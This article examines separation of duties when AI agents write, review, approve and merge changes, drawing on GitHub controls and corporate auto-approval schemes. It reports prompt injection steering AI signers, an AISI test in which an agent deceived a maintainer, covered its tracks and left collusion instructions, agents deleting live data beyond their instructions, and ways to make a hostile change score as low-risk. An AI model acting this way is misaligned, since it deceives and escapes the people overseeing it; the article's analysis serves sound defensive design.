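# Separation of duties between AI agents and human signers in change control

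## Gates, signatures and the rule against approving one's own work

Change control is the set of procedures an organisation uses to decide which changes to a working system may take effect and to record each decision. Banks apply it to the software that moves money, and chemical plants apply it to the programs that open and close valves. Its central device is the gate, a point that a change cannot pass until it meets stated conditions. Some conditions are mechanical, such as a passing test, while others require a decision by someone with authority.

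The author of a change is whoever prepared it. The signer is the party whose approval the gate counts as authorisation, and the executor is the account, script or agent that then carries out the change. Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both prepare and authorise a sensitive change. For most of the rule's history, the parties were assumed to be people, but this now needs to be stated because of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to edit files, run commands or submit approvals. According to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's model Claude writes about 80% of the code that joins the company's shared codebase, and agents there also review, approve and release changes.

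### From bookkeeping to computing

Bookkeepers worked out the rule long before computers. The clerk who takes in cash does not also keep the ledger of what the till should hold, and the person who writes the cheques does not check them against the bank statement. A clerk who did both jobs could steal or make a mistake, then adjust the books to match. When the jobs are split, the second person may catch honest mistakes, and hiding a theft requires the two to collude, which is the rule's known weakness.

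*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computer security. One of them, separation of privilege, is closely related to the bookkeepers' rule. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because the keys can be given to different programs, organisations or people, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command. Because programs can be keyholders, the principle supports letting an agent hold one of the keys. But the protection depends on one failure not compromising both keyholders, and two agents that fail in the same way would weaken it.

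David Clark and David Wilson gave the rule its best-known commercial form in 1987. They argued that military computer security mostly protected secrets, while businesses mostly needed accurate records. In the Clark-Wilson model, users handle important data only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Someone must certify that the list separates conflicting duties, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. Auditing and security standards have since adopted the rule in their own wording.

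A list like that fixes separation by role. If Alice is a payments clerk and Bob a payments supervisor, Alice always prepares payments and Bob always authorises them. In 1990, Nash and Poland described a looser policy that businesses used, called dynamic separation of duty. Under this policy, Alice and Bob may authorise each other's payments but not their own, so the system has to track who did what to each payment. Nash and Poland also found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duty, but still failed the Clark-Wilson rules.

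Software teams mostly use dynamic separation, which is checked for each change, because a team of three engineers can hardly spare one just to sign. A rule fixed by role can exclude agents from signing in one line, but a rule checked for each change requires only that the signer differ from the author and doesn't define what makes two parties different.

### One change, step by step

Programmers keep their code in a repository, which stores every past version, usually on a hosting platform such as GitHub. A repository has branches, or parallel lines of work, and the team treats one of them, often named main, as the shared version. Merging a change means adding it to a shared branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the settings, together called branch protection, that block a merge until it has the required approvals and checks. Administrators choose which settings to turn on and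 are exempt from them by default.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) follows one fairly typical change through such a gate at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. The change's author first saves edits as commits on a separate branch. Git, the version-control program, labels each commit with a digest, a short value computed from exact bytes, so any alteration produces a different label. The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change once it has passed its checks and been approved. The Bashi pull request came from an engineer's account and changed 922 lines. Its four commits carried trailers, lines at the end of a commit message, that marked an agent's part in the work.

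Next, automated checks typically build the program, run its tests and scan the code for known kinds of fault. GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if it ends as successful, skipped or neutral, so a change can pass this gate even if a required check never ran. Unless the team relaxes the setting, the branch must also be up to date with main, because two changes that each pass alone may fail together.

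Then someone other than the author reads the diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes, and submits a review that approves, requests changes or comments. The team can require several approvals, or approval from a code owner, a person or group in charge of particular files. If new commits arrive after an approval, the signer has approved a different version from the one that will merge. GitHub can dismiss such stale approvals, or require that someone other than the last person to add commits approve the latest version. In the Bashi example, a script added a commit to bring the branch up to date, a reviewer approved that final version, and the required check passed on it.

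The technical lead's account merged the change 0.7 minutes later. The executor doesn't have to be the signer, and a team can have the platform merge automatically once every condition is met. Deployment, the last step, puts the merged code onto the machines that customers use. Some teams add another gate at this step, with its own named reviewers. Bashi automatically deploys whatever enters a branch called production, so the protection on that branch is the final gate.

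*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) maps the records these steps leave, using the documentation of four coding agents and of GitHub's controls. Manji lists the GitHub fields that hold most of these records.

| Step | Party acting | Record left |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Author | Commits with their digests, the account that opened the request, any agent trailer |
| Automated checks | Test machines | Name of the check, version tested, start and finish times, result |
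| Approval | Signer | Approving account, state of the review, version approved, time |
| Merge | Executor | Merging account, time, resulting commit |
| Deployment | Executor, sometimes after a further signer | An approval for that environment, where the team has set one up |

Deployment is the least recorded step. Farrag and Saber found that three of the four agents' vendors document no record for it. Commits, pull requests and merges have no stated expiry date, while GitHub's audit log, a separate list of events across an organisation, keeps review entries for 180 days. In their account, an approval records that a party with authority performed an act, but not what that party understood.

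### The same structure elsewhere

Much besides ordinary program code now passes through the same kind of gate. Many companies describe their servers, networks and access permissions in text files, and a tool adjusts the real equipment to match. Bashi manages its cloud infrastructure this way. Its required check also covers database migrations, the scripts that alter the structure of a database. Unlike a faulty web page, a bad migration can destroy data that no later merge will restore.

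Industrial plants use an older version of this separation, in which a paper form may take the place of the software platform. When an engineer revises the programmable controller logic that runs a pump or a furnace, a careful plant keeps author, signer and executor separate by having a second engineer check the revision, a manager authorise it, and a technician load it during a planned stop. Nearly all published measurements of AI agents at approval gates come from software delivery, so conclusions about plants rest on analogy.

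An agent's own instructions belong on the list too. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can review pull requests, and since June 2026 its reviews have drawn on a file named AGENTS.md in the repository (GitHub, 2026). Anyone who edits that file changes how Copilot reviews later work. Anthropic likewise keeps its secure-coding guidance in files that Claude follows as it writes code, and updates them when an agent discovers a new class of bug. Farrag and Saber report that when a pull request alters the policy for approving pull requests, Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, applies the version of the policy already on the shared branch or, failing that, requires a human review.

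### An account in place of a person

In all the software cases, the test for separation is whether the account that approved a request differs from the account that opened it. The test does not check who is behind each account. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary already distinguished accounts from people. It defines a "principal", the entity to which a computer system grants authority, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system", and calls the individual behind it a "user". Organisations closed the gap outside the software by giving each employee an account, forbidding password sharing, and assuming that a click on the approve button came from a person who had at least opened the page.

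Agents undo that arrangement in two ways. An agent can work through a person's account, as agents did at Bashi, and the platform then records an ordinary approval by that person. Or a person can direct an agent that has its own account and then approve its work, so that two accounts represent what is arguably one party. GitHub guards against the second case for its own coding agent. Farrag and Saber note that where a team requires approvals, an approval from the user who assigned the task does not count towards the required number, which in effect treats whoever asked for a change as one of its authors.

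### Writing, reviewing, approving, executing

An agent can perform four acts on a change, and they carry very different levels of authority. Writing the change carries the least, because a change on a separate branch has no effect until it is merged. Agents are also most common at this step. Chung (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, examined 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools. With three of them (Cursor, Copilot and Cognition's Devin), agents started at least 96% of the work.

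Reviewing means examining the change and reporting on it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that this assessment does not count towards the merge requirements. Human reviewers tend to read and approve in one sitting, so there was little reason to record the two steps separately. With agents, however, an agent may read every line while a person only submits the approval, or a person may make the decision and have an agent submit it.

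Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that satisfy a repository's required-approvals rule. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to chosen files, and new commits cancel its approval just as they would a person's. Cursor documents a similar product, which approves pull requests if it scores their risk below a limit the customer sets. Farrag and Saber distinguish older bots that approve changes by a fixed rule, such as accepting any minor library update that passes its tests, from a product that assesses the particular change before approving it.

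In Chung's data, agents approved only a small fraction of pull requests, and humans almost always had the final authority to merge. That count came out in May 2026, before GitHub's feature. It also depends on classifying approvers correctly, and an agent that signed through a person's account could have been counted as human.

Executing covers merging and deployment. According to Clinton, an internal agent merges more than half of all code at Anthropic. This is compatible with separation of duties as long as the executor carries out what a signer has authorised and has no say in what counts as authorised. Companies can also withhold permission to execute altogether. When an alert fires at Anthropic, an agent reads the logs, works out the cause and sometimes writes the fix, but it has no permission to deploy the fix.

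Most of the disagreement is about who can approve changes. One position requires a named person to sign off on every change, no matter how much of the writing, reviewing and executing agents do. Another groups changes into risk tiers by the harm they could do, with one approval rule per tier, and requires a human signature only where that harm is serious. The most permissive position would let AI reviewers approve changes by default, while people set the rules, handle exceptions and check a sample afterwards.

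## The case for reserving every signature to a named person

Those who want a named person behind every approval can accept that an agent may review a change more carefully than a colleague would. They object only to the agent giving the approval that makes the change binding on everyone else. In their view, an agent, however good it becomes, is like a proofreader who may find every mistake in a contract but has no power to sign it.

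Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, state the principle that agents may be subject to the "governance plane", the set of published rules that a system enforces, but may never be its authors. By "author" they mean the party whose act makes a document binding, whoever wrote its text. Change control calls this party the signer. They wrote the principle for data-sharing policies. The case for extending it to changes in general rests on four arguments, which vary considerably in scope.

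### Someone to answer for the change

A signature names someone who must answer if the change goes wrong. Contracts over shared data work, in Lee and Lee's account, because behind the software stands an organisation that others can sue. An agent "has no legal personality", its operator can create and delete it at will, and it can delegate work to further agents that the other side has never heard of. Nobody can sue it or dismiss it. A person who signs has a job and a reputation to lose, and so has a reason to read the change first. (Whether any law or standard demands a human signer is a separate matter.)

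This argument establishes that some person should be answerable for each change, but not that a person should sign each one. A manager who switches on automatic approval, chooses the files it covers and accepts the risk in writing has also taken responsibility, and the organisation remains liable either way. Supporters of mandatory signatures can reply that this kind of responsibility is worth little, because the manager approved a setting months earlier and never saw the change, and it is hard to blame people for faults they had no chance to notice. This is fair, but it applies equally to a signer who clicks without reading, and the approval record looks the same whether or not the signer read the change.

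### Text that steers the signer

An agent receives both its instructions and its working material as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. An agent that signs off on a change has to read it first, so whoever wrote the change could include instructions that get the agent to approve it.

Lee and Lee cite an earlier test in which agents built on GPT-4 followed injected instructions about 24% of the time, and nearly twice as often when the attacker reinforced them. GPT-4 is an old model, so this figure is a poor guide to current rates. Lee and Lee also cite a more useful result, which compares remedies. Agents made unauthorised calls at rates between 48.5% and 68.5% when only the prompt forbade certain tools, and made none when software hid those tools from them.

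*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at Amazon for running agents, goes further. It assumes that the model will do whatever the planted text tells it, and limits the harm that a hijacked model can do. For example, the system gives a suspect web page to a fresh agent with no permissions, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in return. Even if the page hijacks that agent, it can pass on at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information. That is a tight limit for most jobs, but it does not protect a signer, whose approval is a single "yes". The paper acknowledges the general point that the limit restricts how far a page can steer an answer but does not prevent a wrong one.

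A reassuring description or an invented emergency can also lead a tired engineer to approve a bad change. But people don't obey a comment in a file merely because they have read it. An attacker also has to deceive each person separately, whereas a phrase that manipulates one copy of a model may well work on the others.

### Many copies, one weakness

If an organisation lets one model sign at every approval gate, a fault that gets past one copy may get past every copy, and can do so in minutes. Human reviewers also share habits and blind spots, but they work more slowly and are rarely identical.

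In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents built on seven models a hacking challenge, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The misconduct clustered by model, but the other 34 runs of Mythos 5 showed none of it, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Copies of a model seem to share a tendency without always acting on it.

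That tendency can also change between versions. Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. An organisation that used one model for every signature would change the behaviour of all its signers at once when it upgraded.

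In the AISI test, one agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. Separation of duties has long been vulnerable to collusion, and these agents colluded without arranging it in advance.

These arguments count against letting the same model submit and approve a change, or approve changes at every gate. They don't show that the approver must be a person, since a different model might fail differently, and how far models' errors overlap has to be measured. The argument about speed is weaker still, because a cap on merges per hour would limit how many bad changes can land before anyone notices, as a human signature does.

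### Authority that widens itself

The last argument is that an agent able to approve changes to its own permissions can start with little authority and end with a lot. Lee and Lee call it an authorship hazard when an agent writes a policy that it is also bound by. They apply the term even when one agent drafts the policy and another has to obey it, if an attacker could reach both.

Changes of this kind can be hard to recognise. Lee and Lee modelled an agreement covering certificates of origin, the trade documents that state where goods were made, and tested 90 single edits to it, checking each against 344,512 possible requests for data. With no gate in place, 75 of the edits changed what someone could see or what duties they owed. Six of those only moved a field into a less sensitive class without changing the policy's text, and a checker that read only the text passed all six. Moving the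 consignee, the party receiving the goods, into the public class allowed 80 requests that the rules had previously refused, though to a reviewer the edit would look like a label correction.

A checker can also miss changes to the text itself. Under a narrow reading of its conditions, Lee and Lee's checker passed 33 of the 69 text edits that had an effect. Under a broad reading it passed none of them, but it also flagged all 15 edits that changed nothing. Lee and Lee designed the edits as attacks, so the counts show that the hazard is real but don't measure how often it would arise.

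For the changes it covers, this is the strongest of the four arguments, because a gate that the agent can rewrite doesn't constrain the agent. But it covers only permissions, approval policies, gate settings and the instructions that agents follow. It gives no reason for a person to sign a change to the colour of a web page. Supporters can point to the six reclassifications and answer that nobody knows in advance which changes touch authority, so a person should sign them all. That answer is persuasive for systems where links to authority are common and poorly mapped, but less so for a system whose permissions sit in a few known files.

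### Designs that adopt part of the view

L3M reserves two acts to people. One is "blessing" a Makefile, a file that lists the commands for building a program. An agent may edit a Makefile, but L3M runs it only after a person has blessed it with a command that no agent can issue. The command computes a digest of the Makefile, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and stores the digest where no agent can write. After any later edit, L3M will not run the Makefile until a person blesses it again.

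The other act is publishing a persona, the shared set of instructions for agents in a given role. An agent may revise its own copy, but a person decides whether the revision reaches the others. Similarly, an agent can pass some of its authority to agents it creates, but it can't add to its own. Eisenach and colleagues have a machine-checked proof of this for the records that agents can write.

Elsewhere L3M is much more permissive than this view allows. An agent needs no approval for actions that L3M can undo or whose reach a person has limited in advance. A second model reviews all other actions, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree after a short exchange. Eisenach and colleagues tried this on 37 programming tasks, reviewing only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The models deadlocked on 2.4% of reviewed calls, and the trial used a preset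 answer in place of a person's decision. The L3M team also warns that "a human can still approve a bad call".

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents with some of the same features. Before it starts, an agent must declare which actions a person will confirm, such as committing code or deploying a service, and it can't extend its own capabilities while running.

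The design by Lee and Lee of the Korea Trade Network comes closer to the full view, though only for one kind of document. It is for a dataspace, where companies share data under contracts that software enforces. An agent inside an exporting company reads the company's tables and drafts a policy on who may see what, along with a mapping of the data into a shared format. A person reviews the draft, and if they approve it, a separate service issues a short-lived, single-use credential that matches the digest of that exact draft. The publishing system accepts nothing else. The agent can't reach the service or the publishing system, so it can't publish its own drafts. Lee and Lee give a short proof that no sequence of the agent's own actions can alter the published rules.

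Lee and Lee acknowledge that the proof covers only "the system's smaller half". The agent still writes the drafts that the person reviews. If drafts arrive faster than people can study them, approval becomes a formality, and whoever controls the drafts in effect decides what gets published. Lee and Lee describe this influence as "bounded, not closed". To limit it, they show reviewers only what differs from the published version, send changes that might loosen a rule to two approvers, and cap how many of those reviews each approver may handle in a period. They did not measure how often reviewers would catch a hostile draft.

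The cap does make the cost of human signatures calculable. Suppose that *N* companies each submit *λ* drafts per period, that a share *s* of the drafts needs the stricter review, and that *K* approvers complete *C* reviews each. The queue stops growing only if

*N* × *λ* × *s* ≤ *K* × *C*.

In Lee and Lee's simulations, an approver who handled 20 reviews per period could serve 20 to 138 companies, depending mainly on how often the companies submitted drafts. The calculation leaves out routine drafts, which a person must also approve. If one central pool handled those too, *s* would be 1, and an approver could serve 100 companies that each submitted one draft every five periods, or 20 that each submitted one every period.

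### Would a second signer have helped?

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software for its users. On 18 July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, a Replit user, wrote in a post reproduced by The Stack that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him restoring the data would not work, but that he recovered it himself. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by NDTV that the agent had deleted live data, and called this "unacceptable".

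A signer would very probably have stopped the deletion, since Lemkin had already forbidden any change. But the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could disregard, and no gate blocked its access to the database. The remedies Tom's Hardware lists don't include a second signer. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan, and promised better backups. For an accident during development, separating the databases is arguably the better fix, because it protects the live data even when nobody is watching the agent.

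The second case comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (19 February 2026), engineers there let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use to track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers operating them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

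Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. It also said it had added "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

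This incident gives the best support for a second signature. A colleague asked to approve deleting a live environment would have had an obvious reason to object, and Amazon's remedy suggests that it thought so too. Kiro asks its operator for permission by default, but an operator who approves their own agent's proposal is hardly a second party. The incident doesn't show that the second signer had to be human, since a reviewing agent or a fixed rule against deleting live environments might also have blocked the request. Amazon also traced the fault to a particular engineer's access without needing a signature, which slightly weakens the accountability argument.

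Amazon has denied reports of a further approval rule after outages on its shopping site in March 2026. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, described a promise in internal documents of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon said that only one of the outages involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. On that account, a person had already made the decision, and a second signer, who might have asked the same agent, would have helped only if they recognized that the advice was wrong.

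In the AISI test, a human signer stopped the change. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project in an attempt to solve the challenge. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide what code is accepted, and used fake accounts to press one of them to approve the submission. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

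The test conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and not told the agent to avoid deceiving outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real. In its initial statement, reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. The company later said, according to eWeek, that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed.

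The maintainer refused under deliberate pressure, which is a success for the human signature. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show how an AI reviewer would have done in the maintainer's place. An AI reviewer would have been attacked too, since the agent also planted instructions for other people's AI tools to pick up. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because it rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

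## The case for human signatures only on high-risk changes

The maintainer in the AISI test had good reason to study a suspicious submission, but most changes are routine, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation or deleting an unused function. A colleague still has to stop work to approve them. Supporters of risk tiers argue that these approvals use up attention that the few dangerous changes need, and that only the dangerous ones should require a person's signature.

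The argument can be put as a sum. Suppose that a change has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault, that the fault would cost *c*, and that a reviewer who spends *t* hours on the change has a probability *d* of catching it. Each hour of review then prevents, on average, a loss of

*p* × *c* × *d* / *t*.

A documentation fix with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1,000 of harm has an expected harm of 10 cents. A database migration with a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100,000 of harm has an expected harm of $1,000. Even if the migration takes 20 times as long to review, an hour spent reviewing it prevents 500 times as much expected harm, provided the reviewer is equally likely to catch either fault.

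Agents now write changes faster than people can read them, so companies have to ration review. Supporters of requiring signatures only on high-risk changes would rather ration it openly than leave it to tired engineers who click approve. But the calculation helps only if a company can estimate *p* and *c* before a person has read the change, so the case depends on how well the company can sort changes by risk without human review.

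### How Meta sorts its changes

The most detailed public account is *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). It describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, where a "diff" is a proposed change), which approves and merges changes that pass every stage and sends the rest to a human reviewer. RADAR can therefore act as both signer and executor.

It first sorts changes by source. Some come from people, and some from scripts that make the same kind of edit across many files, either by a fixed rule or with a language model. Others come from RACER, Meta's coding agent, which works from runbooks, stored prompts that each describe one kind of task, such as removing dead code.

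| Source | What Meta vets in advance | Usual risk-score limit | Does an AI reviewer read each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script with a fixed rule | The script | None | No |
| Script using a language model | The script's configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | Its record over 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks on an approved list | Yes |
| Person | Job role and on-call duty; for interns, 60 days' employment | Safest 5% | Yes |

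A runbook needs a clean record before RADAR will merge its work. Its changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in live systems) over the previous 60 days, and engineers must have rejected few of them in review and undone few after merging. Meta also requires a minimum number of merged changes, but Adams and colleagues don't give it. The minimum matters because a clean record over *n* changes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true incident rate of up to about 3/*n*, so 300 changes without an incident can't rule out a rate of one per hundred. Daily caps of between 10 and 2,000 changes limit how fast a single runbook can do damage, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas.

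RADAR does not approve changes to open-source code, code for which Meta requires additional reviews, or code in scope for audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on public companies' financial reporting. For changes written by people, it also excludes those that contain certain file types or phrases and those that a reviewer has already rejected.

In the third stage, a machine-learning model gives each change a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to cause harm, chiefly a production incident, and ranks it against other changes. A limit of P20 lets through only the safest 20%, and P50 the safest half. The score mainly estimates *p*, the chance of a fault, and takes little account of *c*, the damage a fault would do. A change that will almost certainly work but would be ruinous if it failed could therefore get a low score. Meta relies on the exclusions to catch at least some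 of these changes.

A language model then checks the code for safe categories, such as formatting, added tests and the removal of dead code, and for warning signs, such as logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. To accept a change, it must place every part in a safe category, find no warning signs, and rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is right when it gives a rating of 8. They also write that the model may pass automated changes that alter what a program does if it judges them correct and low-risk, which is much broader than the safe categories above.

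Automated changes that pass all this wait for a set period before RADAR merges them, and a person can reject them during that time. This right to object differs from a signature because nobody has to look at the change. When a change written by a person passes, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review, so only software has checked the author's work.

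The approach has spread beyond Meta's internal code. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an open-source version that lets an AI reviewer approve changes to PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, if they come from the project's maintainers.

### The effect of choosing safe changes

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. These ratios don't show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do.

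Suppose a score ranks 10,000 changes fairly well by risk. The safest 5,000 go to an AI reviewer and cause 1 incident, and the riskier 5,000 go to people and cause 50. The AI-reviewed changes have one fiftieth the incident rate, but the sorting alone could produce that difference, even if neither the AI nor the people caught a single fault.

Meta's risk score alone could produce much of such a gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone reviews either. The exclusions and the AI reviewer's safe categories would widen the gap. Adams and colleagues write that their comparison is "not a causal estimate", because Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random.

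The counting method could also make the ratios look better than they are. It divides reverts and incidents by all the changes RADAR reviewed, but RADAR did not merge 38% of those, and some may never have been merged at all. If none of that 38% was merged, and the comparison group held only merged changes, the revert rate per merged change would be a little over half that of other changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first.

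Meta also loosened a score limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this let more changes through without making the system less safe. RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues give no earlier figure. The revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 changes, so they can't show whether incidents became more common after Meta loosened the limit.

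According to a footnote, experts examined every incident by hand, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This awkward wording seems to mean that a human reviewer would have missed them all. If so, requiring a signature on those changes would have prevented none of the incidents. But the experts made this judgement afterwards, and the paper doesn't explain how they reached it or give the number of incidents. A better test would send a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes with those of the rest.

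### Four companies with simpler rules

Vercel, which hosts websites, came closer to that test. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how a language model reads each pull request in a repository that receives over 400 a week and labels it high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high risk and need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, tests, documentation and features that are switched off count as low risk, and Vercel's agent approves them. Regardless of the model's label, a change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to files with designated code owners always need a human reviewer.

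During the trial, 671 low-risk changes merged without human review, and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that did get a review. Vercel calls the reviewed changes a control group and concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. But the 513 appear to be the 43% of low-risk changes that people reviewed voluntarily, and engineers may well have asked for a review when they were unsure of their work. There were also only two reverts, and if the two groups were equally safe, both would still fall among the reviewed changes about 19% of the time. Vercel's upper estimate of the revert rate for unreviewed changes, 0.6%, is higher than the 0.39% it observed for reviewed ones.

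Vercel has evidence for the claim about attention. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9.0 hours, down from 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Some of that rise may have come from the warning that Vercel's agent began posting on high-risk changes, since a reviewer who reads a security warning will probably look for security problems. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with barely a look fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a human had approved, so sending a dangerous change to a person doesn't guarantee that the person will notice the danger.

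The company has a stake in these results because it offers customers both the agent that approves the changes and the gateway that carries requests to the language model.

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, sorts changes mainly by size and complexity. *AI is approving our pull requests*, published by the company, describes a group of agents that each check a different aspect of a change, such as its safety, its logic or whether the code matches its description. The system won't approve a change that is too large or too broad, and tells the engineer to split it up. Any engineer can ask for a human reviewer instead. Over 19% of pull requests across Intercom's two main codebases now merge on AI approval alone.

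Intercom's results are weak evidence about AI approval. Its pilot covered just over 100 changes, and engineers reverted none of them. In the first four weeks of wider use, another 497 changes went from writing to release without a human reviewer. Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend, the part of its software that runs on servers, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. At a revert rate of 0.53%, a hundred changes would most likely produce no reverts whoever reviewed them. The backend figures compare changes by who wrote them, not who approved them. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write by hand may be unusually difficult.

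Intercom's commercial interest is less direct than Vercel's, because it built the reviewer for its own engineers. But it aimed to double its research and development output within 12 months and identified review as one of the biggest obstacles.

Mirage Security uses a list, rather than a model's judgement, to decide which changes need human approval. The list, described in Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, includes infrastructure files, database migrations, login tokens, customer encryption and package dependencies. A person other than the author must approve any change that touches a listed file. An AI reviewer can approve anything else, but the system treats any ambiguous recommendation as a request for changes. Every week, people review all the changes that the AI approved.

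That weekly check is the most demanding safeguard in any of these schemes, but it uses up some of the time the tiers save, and a bad change could be live for days before anyone looks at it. Mirage reports that code changes rose 146% over a year, adjusted for headcount, though it credits this to earlier improvements and describes human review as the problem that remained. It gives no revert or incident rates. The AI reviewer runs on Anthropic's Claude, so Mirage is a customer for this kind of review rather than a seller, but it has an interest in showing its own customers that faster releases still satisfy auditors.

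Anthropic changed its position on human approval within a year. In March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a review product modelled on the company's internal system and said the product "won't approve PRs" because approval was "still a human call". By October, the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had stopped requiring a human reviewer for every change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that a classifier now decides whether a change needs approval from no person, one or two. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Documentation can go through with no human approval, while high-risk changes need two, according to the blogger claudenews (2026) in *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure*. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists the files that always need a person's approval: those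 for billing, those for the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and those that control automated checks.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, and that human can be the author. The only person to look at a change may therefore be the engineer who told Claude to write it. GitHub guards against this when its own coding agent writes the change. The only possible second party is the AI reviewer, and paddo objects that it is also Claude.

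Between June and September, merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen, since exactly twice as many merges with a 40% lower reverted share would mean 20% more reverts. The team made several changes to its process, so the fall in the reverted share can't be credited to the tiers alone, and claudenews suggests that gradual releases may have absorbed some faults before they became obvious.

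Anthropic has the clearest commercial interest of the four. In March it put the average price of an AI review at $15 to $25. It has since begun offering customers tiered approval through *Claude Ship*, a set of agents that review pull requests, fix them and apply a team's approval policy. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that the beta launched in the week of 24 November 2026.

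All of these companies can repair their software quickly. Intercom deploys a merged change in 12 minutes on average, so it can usually withdraw a bad one almost as fast, and the Claude Code team can switch off a new feature without rebuilding the program. Fast reversal keeps *c* low, which helps make it reasonable to skip a signature. A plant that loads new logic into a furnace controller may not be able to reverse it quickly, so a change that looks minor there could belong in the highest tier.

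### Changes made to look harmless

Bookkeepers separated duties to prevent both theft and mistakes, but risk tiers are better suited to preventing mistakes. A risk score based on incidents estimates how likely a change is to go wrong by accident. A dishonest author, or an agent under an attacker's control, can choose a change that gets a low risk score, such as a small edit to an unremarkable file with a dull description. The six reclassifications in Lee and Lee's trade-document test fit this pattern.

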